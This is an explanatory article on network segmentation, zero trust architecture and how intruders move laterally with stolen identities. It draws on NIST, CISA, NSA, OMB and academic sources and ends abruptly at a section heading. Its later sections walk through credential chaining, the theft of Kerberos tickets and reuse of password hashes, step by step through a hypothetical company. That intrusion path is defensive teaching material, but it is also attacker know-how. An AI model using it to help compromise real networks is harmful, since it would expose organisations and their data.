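# Network segmentation and the limiting of lateral movement after an identity is compromised

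## Why networks are divided into zones

Network segmentation divides an organisation's computer systems into zones and restricts what may pass between them. Its main use in security is against lateral movement, the stage of an intrusion in which someone who has taken over one machine or account moves on to others. MITRE's *Network Segmentation* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods and countermeasures, gives two further reasons for it: it leaves fewer places open to attack, and it protects critical assets.

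A machine is any computer on the network, physical or simulated in software. A server is a machine that offers a service to others, such as storing files or delivering mail. Machines reach each other by network address. A firewall is a device or program on the path between them that allows or blocks connections according to rules. A zone, or segment, is a group of machines whose traffic with the rest of the system must pass through a firewall or similar control point. A flat network has almost no control points inside it, so nearly every machine can connect to every other.

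A hypothetical company has 1,000 machines. Of these, 800 are laptops on which staff read mail, browse the web and open documents from strangers. Another 190 are servers that hold customer records, payroll, shared files and the applications staff use. The last 10 run identity and management services, which store the list of accounts, check logins for the other machines, and install software and settings on them. Anyone who controls these 10 machines can, in practice, control the other 990.

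When an employee opens the payroll application, the system has to establish who they are (authentication) and what they may do (authorisation). Two people who have both proved who they are can still have different permissions. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, illustrates authorisation with an airline. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline may want to keep that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

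An identity is the user, service or program that a system recognises and to which it grants permissions. Programs need identities too. A nightly backup job, for example, has to log in to every server it copies. A credential is whatever proves the identity, such as a password, a cryptographic key, a certificate, or the session token that a browser keeps after a login so that the user does not have to type the password again. The blast radius of a compromised machine or account is everything an intruder can reach or damage from it. In a flat network, the blast radius of one laptop may be the whole company, because the intruder can connect to every server and try to get in, though some of those attempts may fail.

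### The argument for containment

The argument for dividing a network into zones starts from the premise that some breach will happen. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder gave a reason that does not depend on any particular technology. Security is a negative requirement, meaning that a system has to prevent every unauthorised use, and its designers can show that it does only if they have anticipated every possible threat. They also reported that penetration exercises on a large number of general-purpose systems had all shown that users could write programs to obtain unauthorised access, and they concluded that no one knew how to build a system without flaws. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, requires designers to assume that breaches will occur and to minimise the damage. This premise is an assumption rather than a measurement,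 but it is a modest one for a sizeable company. If each of 800 laptops has a one-in-a-thousand chance of compromise in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one compromise is about 55 per cent.

The first machine an intruder gets into is rarely the one they want. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance sheet *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024), lateral movement is one of the most common techniques intruders use after a break-in, and it leads them towards more sensitive data and critical systems. The sheet's example is the theft of data on about 40 million payment cards from the retailer Target in 2013. Criminals had obtained the login of a heating and air-conditioning contractor, to which several shops had given access to the corporate network so that it could monitor energy use and temperatures. The same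 network led to the tills, where the criminals planted software that collected the card data. NSA, citing press coverage and a Senate committee's analysis, judges that segmentation and access control would probably have kept the contractor's login away from the payment systems. NSA had the benefit of hindsight, whereas a defender would have had to pick this path out of many beforehand.

If some breach will happen and the first machine compromised is seldom the target, the loss depends on what the intruder can reach from that machine. The expected loss is roughly the chance of a break-in multiplied by the average damage an intruder can do from the point of entry. Software updates and staff training mainly reduce the chance of a break-in, while segmentation limits the damage. Segmentation helps even when nobody foresaw the method of entry, because a firewall that blocks connections from a laptop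 to the customer database blocks them however the intruder got onto the laptop.

The more the company's work requires machines to connect, the less segmentation can limit the damage. Complete isolation would confine every intruder to one machine, but it would defeat the purpose of having a network. Saltzer and Schroeder remarked that, as far as protection and sharing go, the user of a system that offers only isolation might just as well have a private computer. The 800 laptops have to reach mail and file servers. Nearly all 1,000 machines have to reach the identity services, which check logins, so the company's most valuable machines are also among its most widely connected. Every zone therefore has openings, and someone has to find out which connections the work needs before closing the rest.

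Segmentation also does little when the first account an intruder takes over already has the access they want, such as that of an administrator who runs the 10 identity and management machines. CISA therefore presents microsegmentation, which divides a network into very small zones, as an addition to other protections rather than a replacement for them.

### From least privilege to zero trust

The reasoning for dividing networks into zones is older than most of the networks it is now applied to. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles, including least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued for it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that where a mechanism can provide "firewalls", least privilege gives a reason for deciding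 where to put them. They used the word figuratively, since they were writing about programs and users sharing a single computer, and the barriers they described in most detail separated regions of its memory.

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, which they credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, corresponds to what network administrators now call default deny, where the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to permit a connection that people need, somebody soon complains. If the administrator instead keeps a list of forbidden connections and leaves one off, everything keeps working, and the gap may stay open until an intruder finds it.

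Organisations historically put their strongest network controls at the boundary with the internet and largely trusted whatever was inside. As a result, according to *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US standards institute NIST, authenticated users received access to a broad collection of resources, and an attacker who breached the perimeter could move laterally unhindered. "Unhindered" is too strong for organisations that already had some internal boundaries. The NSA is more careful, writing that investment in most networks goes primarily to perimeter defence.

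The NIST publication compares the arrangement to an airport. Passengers go through a security checkpoint and then mix with staff and aircrew in the boarding area, where everyone is trusted because they have passed the checkpoint. The checkpoint cannot apply further rules to people already behind it, so the area behind it should be as small as possible. By 2020, the perimeter also no longer enclosed the whole organisation. Staff worked remotely, some on their own devices, and companies had moved applications to the cloud, on machines owned by other firms.

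Rose and colleagues trace objections to perimeter defence to a US defence strategy named "black core", which shifted attention to the security of individual transactions, and to the Jericho Forum, whose work in 2004 publicised the limits of relying on a single static defence around a large network. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term zero trust. This approach assumes that an attacker is already inside the network. It does not grant access based on network location, so a request from headquarters has to meet the same requirements as one from a café. The system grants access for one session at a time, and permission to use one resource does not carry over to another.

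Zero trust still uses zones, but makes them much smaller. Rose and colleagues write that it focuses on protecting resources, not network segments, yet they count microsegmentation among the ways to build it and observe that most definitions of zero trust still refer to perimeters of some kind. Each zone holds only one application or a few, with a checkpoint directly in front, and an internal network address is no longer enough to enter.

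The US government adopted the approach after an executive order of May 2021. The *Federal Zero Trust Strategy*, issued by the Office of Management and Budget in January 2022 as memorandum M-22-09, set goals for civilian agencies to reach by the end of the 2024 fiscal year. It says zero trust designs aim to "meaningfully isolate environments", so that an adversary who compromises one application cannot easily move on to others. Agencies were to give up broad networks spanning the whole organisation, and users were to log in to applications instead of networks. The only firm requirement on isolation, though, was that each agency submit a roadmap for isolating its applications and environments. CISA later quoted the aim as if it were the requirement, which makes the memorandum sound stricter than it is.

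Many federal agencies still have incomplete zero trust plans. The Government Accountability Office's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a November audit, examined the plans of 22 civilian agencies. As of August 2026, five had addressed the selected federal guidance and 17 had not fully done so. The audit assessed plans, and an agency can install controls without a complete plan for them. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026), a trade press report from the same week, gives a more favourable figure from Greg Bird, a deputy associate director at CISA, who said that 90 per cent of the major agencies had begun implementing zero trust. An agency can have begun without making much progress, however, and neither figure measures how far an intruder could now get. Bird also said that agencies must move on from counting deployed tools to showing, among other things, that the tools limit attackers' movements.

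### Why a compromised identity is the hard case

Zones are less effective against an intruder with a valid login than against one who has to force a way through. Saltzer and Schroeder described protection as a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who checks that something the visitor possesses matches something the guard knows. The guard checks nothing else, so a stranger who has copied the password can get in and take anything inside.

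Suppose an intruder has taken over a payroll clerk's laptop at the example company and captured the clerk's password. The company has segmented its network carefully, and the firewall in front of the payroll server admits only the payroll office's laptops. When the intruder connects from the clerk's laptop, the firewall allows the connection because the source address is permitted, and the server accepts the password because it is correct. Every control works as intended, but the intruder can still read salary records and change bank details because the authorisation rules allow the clerk to do so.

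The firewall would still have blocked an intruder who tried the same password from a laptop in the sales office, and the clerk's laptop cannot reach the customer database. But the boundary has to let the clerk work, so it cannot keep an intruder with the clerk's laptop and password out of the systems the clerk's job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication in a general-purpose system with remote access is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. A dishonest clerk and a stranger with the clerk's password can produce the same connections.

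Stronger authentication removes part of the problem. OMB required agency staff to use login methods that resist phishing, in which a fake login page or message tricks people into giving up their credentials. It also required access decisions to consider at least one fact about the device, such as whether the agency knows it or whether its software is up to date. Together, these requirements make a phished password of little use on a stranger's machine. They do much less against an intruder who controls the clerk's own laptop after the clerk has logged in, because the device is the right one and the login was genuine. Rose and colleagues propose that the system keep evaluating each session and require a fresh login when activity looks abnormal. That can catch an intruder who starts downloading the whole salary table, but will probably miss one who changes a single bank account number on an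 ordinary working day.

OMB wants users to sign in once and then go directly to their other applications, partly because a central identity system lets an agency promptly disable a departing employee's accounts and detect unusual behaviour. But with a single login, one stolen session may open every application its owner can use, whatever zones those applications are in. At the example company, these logins all depend on the 10 identity and management machines. An intruder who gains control of the identity service no longer needs to steal credentials one by one, and can create an account with whatever permissions the next server requires.

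## How traffic between zones is controlled

The simplest rules at a control point between zones use only information in the connection itself, mainly the source and destination network addresses. More recent systems also check who is making the request, on what device and in what circumstances.

### One request under a firewall rule

At the example company, a marketing analyst runs reports on the customer database. Her laptop has the network address 10.1.4.23, and the database server has 10.2.0.15. When she opens the reporting program, the laptop requests a connection by sending the server a packet, a small unit of data. The packet contains both addresses, the protocol (the rules for exchanging data) and a port number, which identifies the program on the server that should receive it. The database program uses port 5432, and the program for remote administration uses port 22.

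The laptop and the server are in different zones, so the packet has to pass through the firewall. The firewall compares it with a list of rules from the top down and applies the first one that matches. A short list might look like this, with TCP standing for the protocol that most business applications use:

| Source | Destination | Protocol and port | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing analysts' laptops | Customer database | TCP 5432 | Allow |
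| All laptops | Mail server | TCP 443 | Allow |
| Administration host | All servers | TCP 22 | Allow |
| Anything | Anything | Any | Block |

The analyst's request matches the first rule, so the firewall allows it and records the connection, which lets the server's replies return without a separate rule. The same request from a sales laptop matches only the last rule, which implements default deny and blocks it. The last rule also blocks a request from the analyst's laptop to port 22, because her rule covers the database program and not remote control of the server.

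A flat network can be written in the same notation. *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (2021) compared the networks of a university and a life-care organisation before and after microsegmentation, and it represents the flat version as one rule that allows all internal traffic. A real rule list can come close to this by accident. If an administrator in a hurry adds a line at the top that lets all laptops reach all servers, the narrower rules for laptops stop having any effect, and nobody notices because everything still works.

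These rules are quick to apply and need no special software on the laptop. Their weakness is that they identify people by address. When the analyst works from home, her address is different and the rule no longer matches her traffic.

### The same request with identity and context

CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025) divides the firewall's job between two components. A policy enforcement point sits in the path of the connection and opens or closes it. A policy decision point works out which of the two it should do. CISA sets out the exchange between them in six steps, and the analyst's request would go through them like this:

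1. The analyst requests the customer database, and the request arrives at the enforcement point.
2. The enforcement point sends the decision point a query with her identity and, if the policy needs them, facts about the laptop and the connection.
3. The decision point applies the company's policy rules to the query.
4. Where the rules require more data, the decision point looks them up. They may include the laptop's state of health, the analyst's record of security training, reports of current threats and logs.
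5. The decision point records its decision and passes it on.
6. The enforcement point connects the analyst to the database or refuses her.

A rule can refer to marketing analysts instead of an address such as 10.1.4.23, so it still applies when an analyst works from home. Access can also depend on the circumstances of the connection. In CISA's example, a user on a known device during business hours may have different access from the same user connecting after hours from an unknown device in a foreign country. The system can also repeat its checks during a session and end the session if, for example, the laptop's protective software stops running.

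An intruder who works through the analyst's own laptop during office hours may meet all of these conditions, just as a valid login passes a firewall. The decisions also depend on accurate data. An out-of-date device record can block a healthy laptop or admit one that should have failed.

Designers also have to decide what an enforcement point does when it cannot reach its decision point. If it blocks all traffic, a fault in one service can stop work across the company, but if it allows all traffic, an intruder can get past the controls by causing the fault. Because one decision point may serve many enforcement points, this choice can affect more of the network than it would with a single firewall.

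### Large zones and the barriers around them

Most organisations begin by dividing the network into a few large zones, which is called macrosegmentation. NSA likens this to separating a company's departments, so that someone in IT cannot reach accounting's part of the network. Microsegmentation also divides the network within each department, so that colleagues cannot reach each other's resources unless their work requires it. CISA writes that these smaller zones may cut across older ones, and that in the most advanced designs they follow an application's workflow and their boundaries can change from moment to moment.

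Virtual local area networks, or VLANs, are a common way to create large zones. A switch, the device that connects machines in a building, assigns each machine's traffic to a numbered network and delivers it only within that network. Laptops and servers can therefore share cables but behave as if they were on separate networks. The standard VLAN tag has 12 bits for the number, which leaves 4,094 usable values, plenty for an office but too few for a large data centre that needs a zone for every application.

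A packet going from one VLAN to another has to pass through a router or firewall, where administrators can apply rules. Traffic between two laptops in the same VLAN normally goes straight across the switch without passing through the firewall. If the example company puts all 800 laptops in one VLAN, an intruder on one of them can try to connect to the other 799.

Servers that the public has to reach, such as the one hosting the company's website, usually go in a separate buffer zone called a demilitarised zone (DMZ). The firewall lets anyone on the internet connect to the web server on the port for web pages, and lets the web server connect to one database inside the company. It blocks every other connection from the DMZ into the company's network. An intruder who takes over the web server then has only the database connection as a route into the company, and how much data they can steal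 through it depends on what the web server's account is allowed to read.

For remote administration, companies often use a guarded host, also called a jump host or bastion. Administrators log in to this machine first, and the servers accept remote control only from its address. In a network with 800 laptops and 200 servers, including the 10 identity and management machines, letting any laptop administer any server creates 800 × 200 = 160,000 possible routes for remote control. If only five administrators' laptops can reach the guarded host, and it can reach all 200 servers, the firewall has to permit 5 + 200 = 205 routes. But anyone who controls the host can reach every server, so the company has to protect it about as carefully as the identity service.

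Industrial plants sometimes need a stronger barrier around operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, because an intruder there could damage machinery or injure people. The strictest barrier is physical separation, with no cable or radio link to the office network.

Managers usually want production figures from the plant, and a one-way gateway can supply them. Its fibre-optic link has only a light source at the plant end and only a receiver at the office end, so data can leave the plant but no signal can come back, whatever the software on either side does. Many protocols require an acknowledgement for each message, so programs at both ends have to simulate the missing replies. Engineers cannot repair equipment remotely over the link, and staff may have to carry in software updates on removable drives, which can also bring in malicious software.

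CISA's advice is less drastic. An organisation might separate its plant network from its office network and permit only the traffic its work requires. In April 2026, CISA, the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State published a guide to zero trust for operational technology (CISA, 2026). The guide stresses knowing all the equipment that exists, securing supply chains, and controlling identities and access.

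### Where enforcement takes place

Where a rule is enforced determines what information it can use and how an intruder might get around it. CISA distinguishes five types of enforcement, two of which depend on sharing one physical machine through a hypervisor or containers. A hypervisor is a program that runs several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. A container is a lighter package that holds one application and shares the operating system with other containers.

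| Enforced in | What a rule can use | Where it cannot be installed or has no effect | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network devices | Addresses, ports, and content that is not encrypted | Traffic that does not pass through the device | Someone creates a route around the device |
| The machine itself | The program and user behind a connection, and the machine's condition | Appliances and old or industrial equipment that cannot run the software | An intruder with administrator rights turns it off |
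| Container platform | The service's name, labels and sometimes its certificate | Anything outside the platform | A wrong label gives a service the wrong rules |
| Hypervisor | Which virtual machine sent the traffic | Physical laptops, and hardware that another firm manages | An intruder who controls the hypervisor controls every virtual machine on it |
| Cloud provider's controls | Cloud identities, labels and resource types | Offices and other providers' clouds | Someone with permission to edit the rules opens them |

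Network devices are the easiest place to start, because organisations already own them and know how to run them. CISA cautions that these devices may have limited information about identities, machines and application workflows. Encryption reduces that information further. NSA and CISA's *Implement Network Segmentation and Encryption in Cloud Environments* (2024) recommends encrypting data in transit so that an intruder on the path cannot read or intercept it. This is sound advice, but encryption also hides the content from any firewall meant to inspect it, unless the organisation decrypts the traffic there.

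Rules enforced on the laptop itself, by contrast, follow it wherever it goes, and they can allow the reporting program to reach the database while blocking every other program. An intruder who gains administrator rights on the laptop can disable them, but only on that machine. A host firewall on the database server, if there is one, still refuses the connection. The rules that protect a server should therefore run on the server or in front of it, and not only on the laptops an intruder might use to attack it.

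Containers need particular care because traffic between them is often unrestricted at first. Most organisations that use containers manage them with Kubernetes, a program that groups them into pods, starts them, moves them between machines and replaces those that fail. According to *Enabling Network Policy Enforcement in Service Meshes* (2025), Kubernetes has 83 per cent of the market and by default lets every pod communicate with every other.

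Administrators can add simple network policies that specify which pods may connect. They can also install a service mesh, a layer of software that handles traffic between services and can apply rules to individual applications and requests. The paper describes these detailed rules as laborious, error-prone and often impractical at scale, because there are many services and they change quickly. It treats the simpler policies as a backup where the detailed rules are missing or incomplete. However, the simpler policies can go unenforced without anyone noticing, because Kubernetes accepts them even if the cluster's networking software does not support them.

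Traffic between two virtual machines on the same physical host may never reach a network firewall, but the hypervisor can filter it. This filter runs outside the virtual machines, so an intruder who controls a virtual machine's operating system cannot simply switch it off.

Public cloud customers do not manage the hypervisor, so they have to use the provider's controls. *Microsegmented Cloud Network Architecture Using Open-Source Tools for a Zero Trust Foundation* (2024) proposes giving each business group its own virtual network, then separating the resources inside it by function or sensitivity, for example into low-, moderate- and high-risk applications. Access lists and security groups, which are rules that the provider applies to subnetworks or individual resources, can then enforce the separation.

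Software-defined networking makes many small zones easier to manage by letting a central controller direct traffic and distribute rules to devices. NSA recommends it where practical because it reduces configuration errors as a network grows. NSA also warns that the controller can become a priority target. Someone who can send it commands may be able to turn off the company's internal boundaries from that single point. NSA therefore advises that the controller accept commands only from dedicated accounts with fewer rights than full administrators, and only over encrypted connections where both sides prove their identity.

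CISA expects most organisations to combine several of these types, since none covers everything. It also advises organisations choosing between them to work out how an adversary could bypass each one, and to monitor any bypass route they cannot close.

### Deployment in four phases

Switching a running network to default deny overnight would probably halt much of an organisation's work. CISA recommends moving one application or environment at a time, in four phases that the organisation repeats until it has covered everything it intends to.

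The first phase is choosing what to segment. CISA suggests that beginners favour systems that are easy to move and turn to the most critical ones once they have experience. This lowers the risk of a damaging mistake but leaves the most critical systems exposed for longest.

In the second phase, the organisation identifies what the system depends on and what depends on it. The example company's customer database relies on the identity service to check logins and on a management server for updates. The website, the analysts' reporting program and the nightly backup job rely on the database. A record of the database's recent traffic gives a first list of these dependencies, which CISA advises organisations to check for completeness. NSA also recommends consulting data owners and network teams. In NSA's scheme, this mapping begins as mainly manual work, and only the most advanced organisations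 have a complete inventory of their data flows.

Organizations set the policy in the third phase. Small zones leave an intruder fewer places to go but are harder to develop and maintain than large ones, which may need additional monitoring because an intruder can reach more within them. CISA wants users involved in this phase because they know which tasks a rule might interrupt.

Deployment is the last step and begins with a trial in what CISA calls a permissive mode. The enforcement point allows forbidden connections but reports that the policy would have blocked them. If a nightly backup job appears in these reports, administrators can add the missing rule before blocking begins. CISA also recommends planning how to reverse the change and giving users a clear way to report problems.

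A trial finds only the dependencies that are used while it runs. A job that runs once a year has about an 8 per cent chance of falling within a given 30-day trial, and a quarterly job about a 33 per cent chance. Servers that take over only in an emergency may never appear. A longer trial catches more of these cases, but until it ends an intruder can use every connection that the policy is supposed to block. Someone who reads the trial's reports may notice the intruder.

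CISA describes three unnamed agencies that made the change. One kept its existing network equipment. It first separated its data centre, servers and users from one another, then wrote finer policies and tested them in permissive mode and with a pilot group of users. Another was moving to the cloud and rebuilt its applications there with segmentation included, instead of copying them across unchanged.

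The third agency had branch offices and many remote workers. It gradually moved their traffic to an outside service that applied its policies centrally. Once everyone using an application had moved to the new route, the agency disabled the old direct route, except possibly for legacy systems that still needed it. Disabling the old route is easy to postpone, and an intruder can use it until it is disabled. The three accounts illustrate the phases, but they describe initial approaches and do not report costs, outages or any test of how far an intruder could get afterwards.

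When CISA announced the guidance in July 2025, it said it planned a second, technical guide with detailed implementation scenarios. As of early October 2026, it does not appear to have published one. *Zero Trust Microsegmentation Guidance* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, partly fills the gap with a technical roadmap that covers both office and industrial systems.

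### Deriving rules from observed traffic

Writing rules for individual machines quickly becomes unmanageable. With 1,000 machines, there are 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 possible pairs of source and destination, not counting ports. If administrators can sort the machines into 20 roles, such as web servers, databases and sales laptops, they need rules for at most 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of roles, including traffic within a role. A new web server can then take its rules from its role. Finding out each machine's role is difficult, however, because inventories are often incomplete and large cloud systems change constantly.

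Inferring machines' roles from their traffic goes back at least to *Role Classification of Hosts within Enterprise Networks Based on Connection Patterns* (Tan, 2003). Machines with the same job tend to communicate with the same other machines. Suppose one web server connects to two databases, the identity service and a log server, and another connects to the same two databases, the identity service and a backup server. They share three of the five machines that either contacts, so their similarity is 0.6. A laptop that connects to the identity service, a mail server and a file server shares only one of six with the first web server, so their similarity is about 0.17. A program that groups machines by this measure would put the two web servers together, even if they never contact each other.

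Grouping machines by how heavily they communicate with each other instead produces groups closer to whole applications than to roles. This is also useful, because a company may want a boundary around each application. *NetSlicer* explains why applications are hard to identify from traffic alone. In a Windows data centre, the domain controller, which checks logins, communicates with most of the servers. It connects otherwise unrelated applications, so a clustering program can easily merge them. Each application may also have layers for distributing requests, running the program and storing data, and a good policy has to separate these too.

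A group mostly from Microsoft has adapted role inference to public clouds. *Securing Public Clouds using Dynamic Communication Graphs* (Mani, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes their starting point, periodic summaries of every flow of traffic into or out of each virtual machine. Cloud providers can already collect these summaries without changing the customer's applications and with little effect on their performance. The group uses the summaries to build a communication graph, in which each point is a machine or service and each line connects two that exchanged traffic.

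*Securing Public Cloud Networks with Efficient Role-based Micro-Segmentation* (Mani, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete system that infers the role of each endpoint from flow logs. It combines the communication patterns in those logs with what engineers already know about how such systems work. Administrators can then write policies for roles instead of for individual machines.

Prosecution Insights' *Role Inference on Communication Graphs* (2026) reproduces a US examiner's report on a related Microsoft patent application. The examiner found that the 2023 work already suggested inferring roles from a machine's neighbours, the features of its traffic, and any labels administrators had attached to some machines. The application adds particular ways of using an adjacency matrix (a table of which machines communicate) and reducing it to a smaller set of numbers. The 2025 system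 may differ from the one in the application.

In an evaluation with a real deployment, Mani and colleagues found that their system inferred roles significantly more accurately than existing algorithms. They also reported that it was up to 21.5 times more cost-efficient than Apache Flink, a widely used open-source program for processing streams of data. A large cloud produces so many flow records that the analysis could otherwise cost too much to repeat. However, the 21.5 figure is a best case and covers the cost of processing logs, not of running a segmented network. More accurate roles should lead to better rules, but a machine assigned the wrong role can still lose a connection it needs and gain several it should not have.

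Observed traffic may also include connections that the machines' work doesn't require. If a forgotten test server still copies the customer database every week, a program that learns from traffic will propose a rule to allow the copying. It may also propose rules that allow the traffic of an intruder who was already active when the recording began. Someone who understands the application therefore has to review the proposed rules. The reviewer can compare them with the application's configuration files, which record what its developers intended and often list the services it depends on.

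Some researchers want the rules to keep changing after deployment. *An Explainable Federated Framework for Zero Trust Micro-Segmentation in IIoT Networks* (2026) proposes grouping industrial devices by behaviour and scoring how abnormal that behaviour is. Devices in a group may communicate only while the group's risk score is at or below a threshold. This could contain an intruder without waiting for an administrator, but it could also block legitimate traffic within the group during an unusual event, such as restarting a plant after a fault.

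### The case against fine segmentation

The main practical objection to very small zones is that they can disrupt working systems. Each boundary may block a connection that nobody realized was needed. The people who lose access notice at once, while the benefit, an intrusion that spreads less far, is harder to see. *Why Network Segmentation Projects Fail* (2026) argues that general explanations for failed IT projects do not adequately cover segmentation, and adds causes specific to it. These include mixed infrastructure that makes consistent policy difficult, poor knowledge of what is on the network, the manual work of writing and maintaining rules, and immature tools. It counts concern about outages as a separate cause, since that concern can keep a policy from being enforced even if no outage ever happens. The list draws on industry studies, so it is better evidence that these problems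 occur than of how often they occur.

Exceptions weaken segmentation gradually. For example, a contractor needs access to a server for a month, an administrator adds a rule, and the rule remains after the contractor leaves. Nobody complains about a permission that is no longer needed, so over several years a network can lose much of its segmentation. Expiry dates help, as do reports of rules that no traffic has used for some months, although a rule for an annual job will look unused for most of the year.

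Old equipment, such as a machine tool with an unsupported operating system, may be unable to run any new software. CISA notes that such devices often have weak protection, which makes it more important to restrict access to them. An organisation can put a network firewall in front of the device and limit traffic in both directions. The firewall controls which machines can connect, but it may not identify the person or program that started a connection.

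The rules also need continual maintenance, because every new application or changed dependency can make one wrong. CISA recommends making segmentation policy part of the software release process, so that developers define and test the rules along with the application. This suits organisations with a well-automated release process better than those that install purchased software by hand. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) divides the US defence department's wider zero trust programme, which includes segmentation, into 152 activities over five phases.

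Vendors reply that automation has removed most of these difficulties. Zero Networks' *CISA Guidance Confirms Microsegmentation Is Foundational for Zero Trust*, from a company that sells microsegmentation, concedes that older products were slow to deploy and difficult to configure and scale. It says automated products now suit teams of every size, and that CISA's guidance confirms this. CISA says any organisation can apply its guidance, but also that fine-grained zones can be hard to develop, deploy and maintain.

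TechIntelPro's *Zero Networks Powers CISA's Zero Trust Microsegmentation* cites a survey by the research firm EMA, which found that 82 per cent of organisations plan to adopt microsegmentation within two years and that Zero Networks' product costs 86 per cent less to own than traditional ones. Both figures are vendor-linked. Plans to adopt microsegmentation are weak evidence of adoption, and the cost figure compares one vendor's product with its competitors, so it does not show whether microsegmentation is worth its cost.

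Independent data are scarce. *Towards Zero Trust Architecture* (2026), a pilot survey, asked smaller and larger organisations about zero trust in general. Among the smaller organisations, 52.9 per cent named complexity in managing identities and access as a challenge, and 26.5 per cent named financial investment. Among the larger ones, 33.3 per cent named each. Only 17.6 per cent of the smaller organisations and 26.7 per cent of the larger named less lateral movement as a benefit. The width of the confidence intervals implies only about 34 respondents in one group and 30 in the other, and the intervals overlap on all three questions, so the differences between the groups may be chance. The survey suggests that money is not the only obstacle, and perhaps not the largest one for smaller organisations.

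The objections are strongest against dividing everything finely at once. Some coarse rules take little work and close many routes. Laptops rarely need to accept connections from other laptops, so the example company could block nearly all such traffic with one host firewall policy, after checking for exceptions such as remote support. That would close up to 800 × 799 = 639,200 of the 999,000 possible routes between machines, or about 64 per cent. The policy would not stop a laptop from connecting to the customer database or the identity service. Routes to those systems are far fewer and more dangerous, so the work of finding dependencies and maintaining precise rules is easiest to justify there.

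## How an intruder spreads with stolen identities

Even in a segmented network, an intruder on an ordinary laptop can usually reach several useful servers. To take control of them, the intruder needs a better credential, and can often get one from other people's logins.

### What a login leaves on a machine

An employee types her password in the morning and then opens her mail, the shared files and the customer database without typing it again, because her laptop keeps a credential and presents it for her. Most large companies manage these logins with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for storing accounts and checking what each may use. *HADES* (Liu, Bao and colleagues, 2024), a study of attacks on Active Directory, reports that 90 per cent of the thousand largest US companies use it.

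Active Directory normally checks logins with a protocol called Kerberos. When the employee logs in, her laptop proves to the identity service that it has her password and receives a ticket-granting ticket, which it stores. When she opens the shared files, the laptop presents the stored ticket and receives a service ticket, which it shows to the file server. The service ticket works only at that server, but a thief who steals the ticket-granting ticket can obtain service tickets for everything the employee is allowed to use, by default for about ten hours before that ticket needs renewing.

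Identity systems commonly let a computer make requests for the person logged in to it, so anyone who takes over the computer can make the same requests. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), a study from Microsoft, stresses that this is not a weakness in Kerberos. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (Powell, 2019) uses the term credential residue for the credentials that stay in a machine's memory or cache until the user logs out or the machine restarts. Besides Kerberos tickets, Windows may keep a hash of the password, a scrambled form that an older login protocol accepts as proof of identity, so a thief who copies the hash does not have to work out the password.

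The credentials left on a machine depend on how someone logs in. An administrator who opens a full remote session to change a setting on a laptop usually leaves reusable credentials there. If she makes the change from her own computer with a remote management tool, the laptop receives only a service ticket, which doesn't work anywhere else. Dunagan and colleagues found administrators exposing powerful accounts for tasks they could easily have done with such a tool, such as editing a machine's list of local administrators.

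In credential chaining, an intruder takes a credential left in one machine's memory, uses it to enter a second machine, takes another credential there, and continues. Each step usually requires an account with administrator rights on the next machine, because an ordinary user cannot read other people's credentials from memory. Powell explains that intruders like this method because the logins are authenticated, so they appear authorised and blend in with normal work.

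### A chain through the example company

An intruder uses a malicious attachment to take over a sales representative's laptop at the example company and gains administrator rights on it. That morning, a helpdesk technician had opened a remote session on the laptop to repair its printer settings, then disconnected without logging out. Helpdesk accounts have administrator rights on all 800 laptops. They also have these rights on the file server, because the helpdesk restores files that staff delete by mistake.

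A server administrator has left a session open on the file server while a disk check runs. Her account has administrator rights on all 200 servers, including the 10 identity and management machines.

| What the intruder does | Traffic at the firewall | Why it gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the sales laptop from outside | The laptop opens an encrypted connection to a website | Staff need to browse the web |
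| Copies the technician's ticket from the laptop's memory | None | Nothing has crossed the network |
| Obtains service tickets as the technician | The laptop contacts the identity service | Every machine has to check logins there |
| Enters other laptops as the technician | None, if the laptops share a VLAN | The switch delivers the traffic directly |
| Enters the file server as the technician | The laptop connects to the file-sharing port | All staff use shared files |
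| Copies the server administrator's ticket from the file server's memory | None | Nothing has crossed the network |
| Creates a new administrator account as the server administrator | The file server connects to the directory port of the identity service | Servers look up accounts there all day |

On Windows, the rule that allows file sharing can also allow remote administration, and the rule that allows directory lookups also allows changes to accounts, because each pair uses the same port. A rule that lists only addresses and ports therefore cannot distinguish a sales representative opening a spreadsheet from an intruder installing a program with the technician's rights.

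A guarded host for remote administration would not necessarily have helped. The server administrator may have gone through it, as the company required, and still left her ticket on the file server. The intruder never needed the remote-control port that the host protects. Blocking connections between laptops would have kept the intruder off the other 799 laptops, but not off the file server, which leads to the identity service.

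An identity-aware rule that accepted helpdesk logins only from helpdesk machines could have stopped the intruder's spread. The company could also have blocked the server administrator's account from logging in to machines that the helpdesk controls, which is the idea behind tiering.

The intruder was lucky to find the technician's ticket at once, but could have waited for one. Suppose five technicians each open sessions on eight different laptops a day, chosen at random. Each day, 40 of the 800 laptops, or 5 per cent, then hold a technician's ticket. An intruder who stays on one laptop for 20 working days has about a 64 per cent chance of finding one. The intruder could shorten the wait by causing a fault that the employee will report to the helpdesk.

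Liu and colleagues show a similar chain in a dataset that imitates the methods of a known hacking group. The intruder explored the network from a workstation, moved to the mail server, obtained a second user's password hash and used it to enter a server that held the data.

### The identity snowball attack

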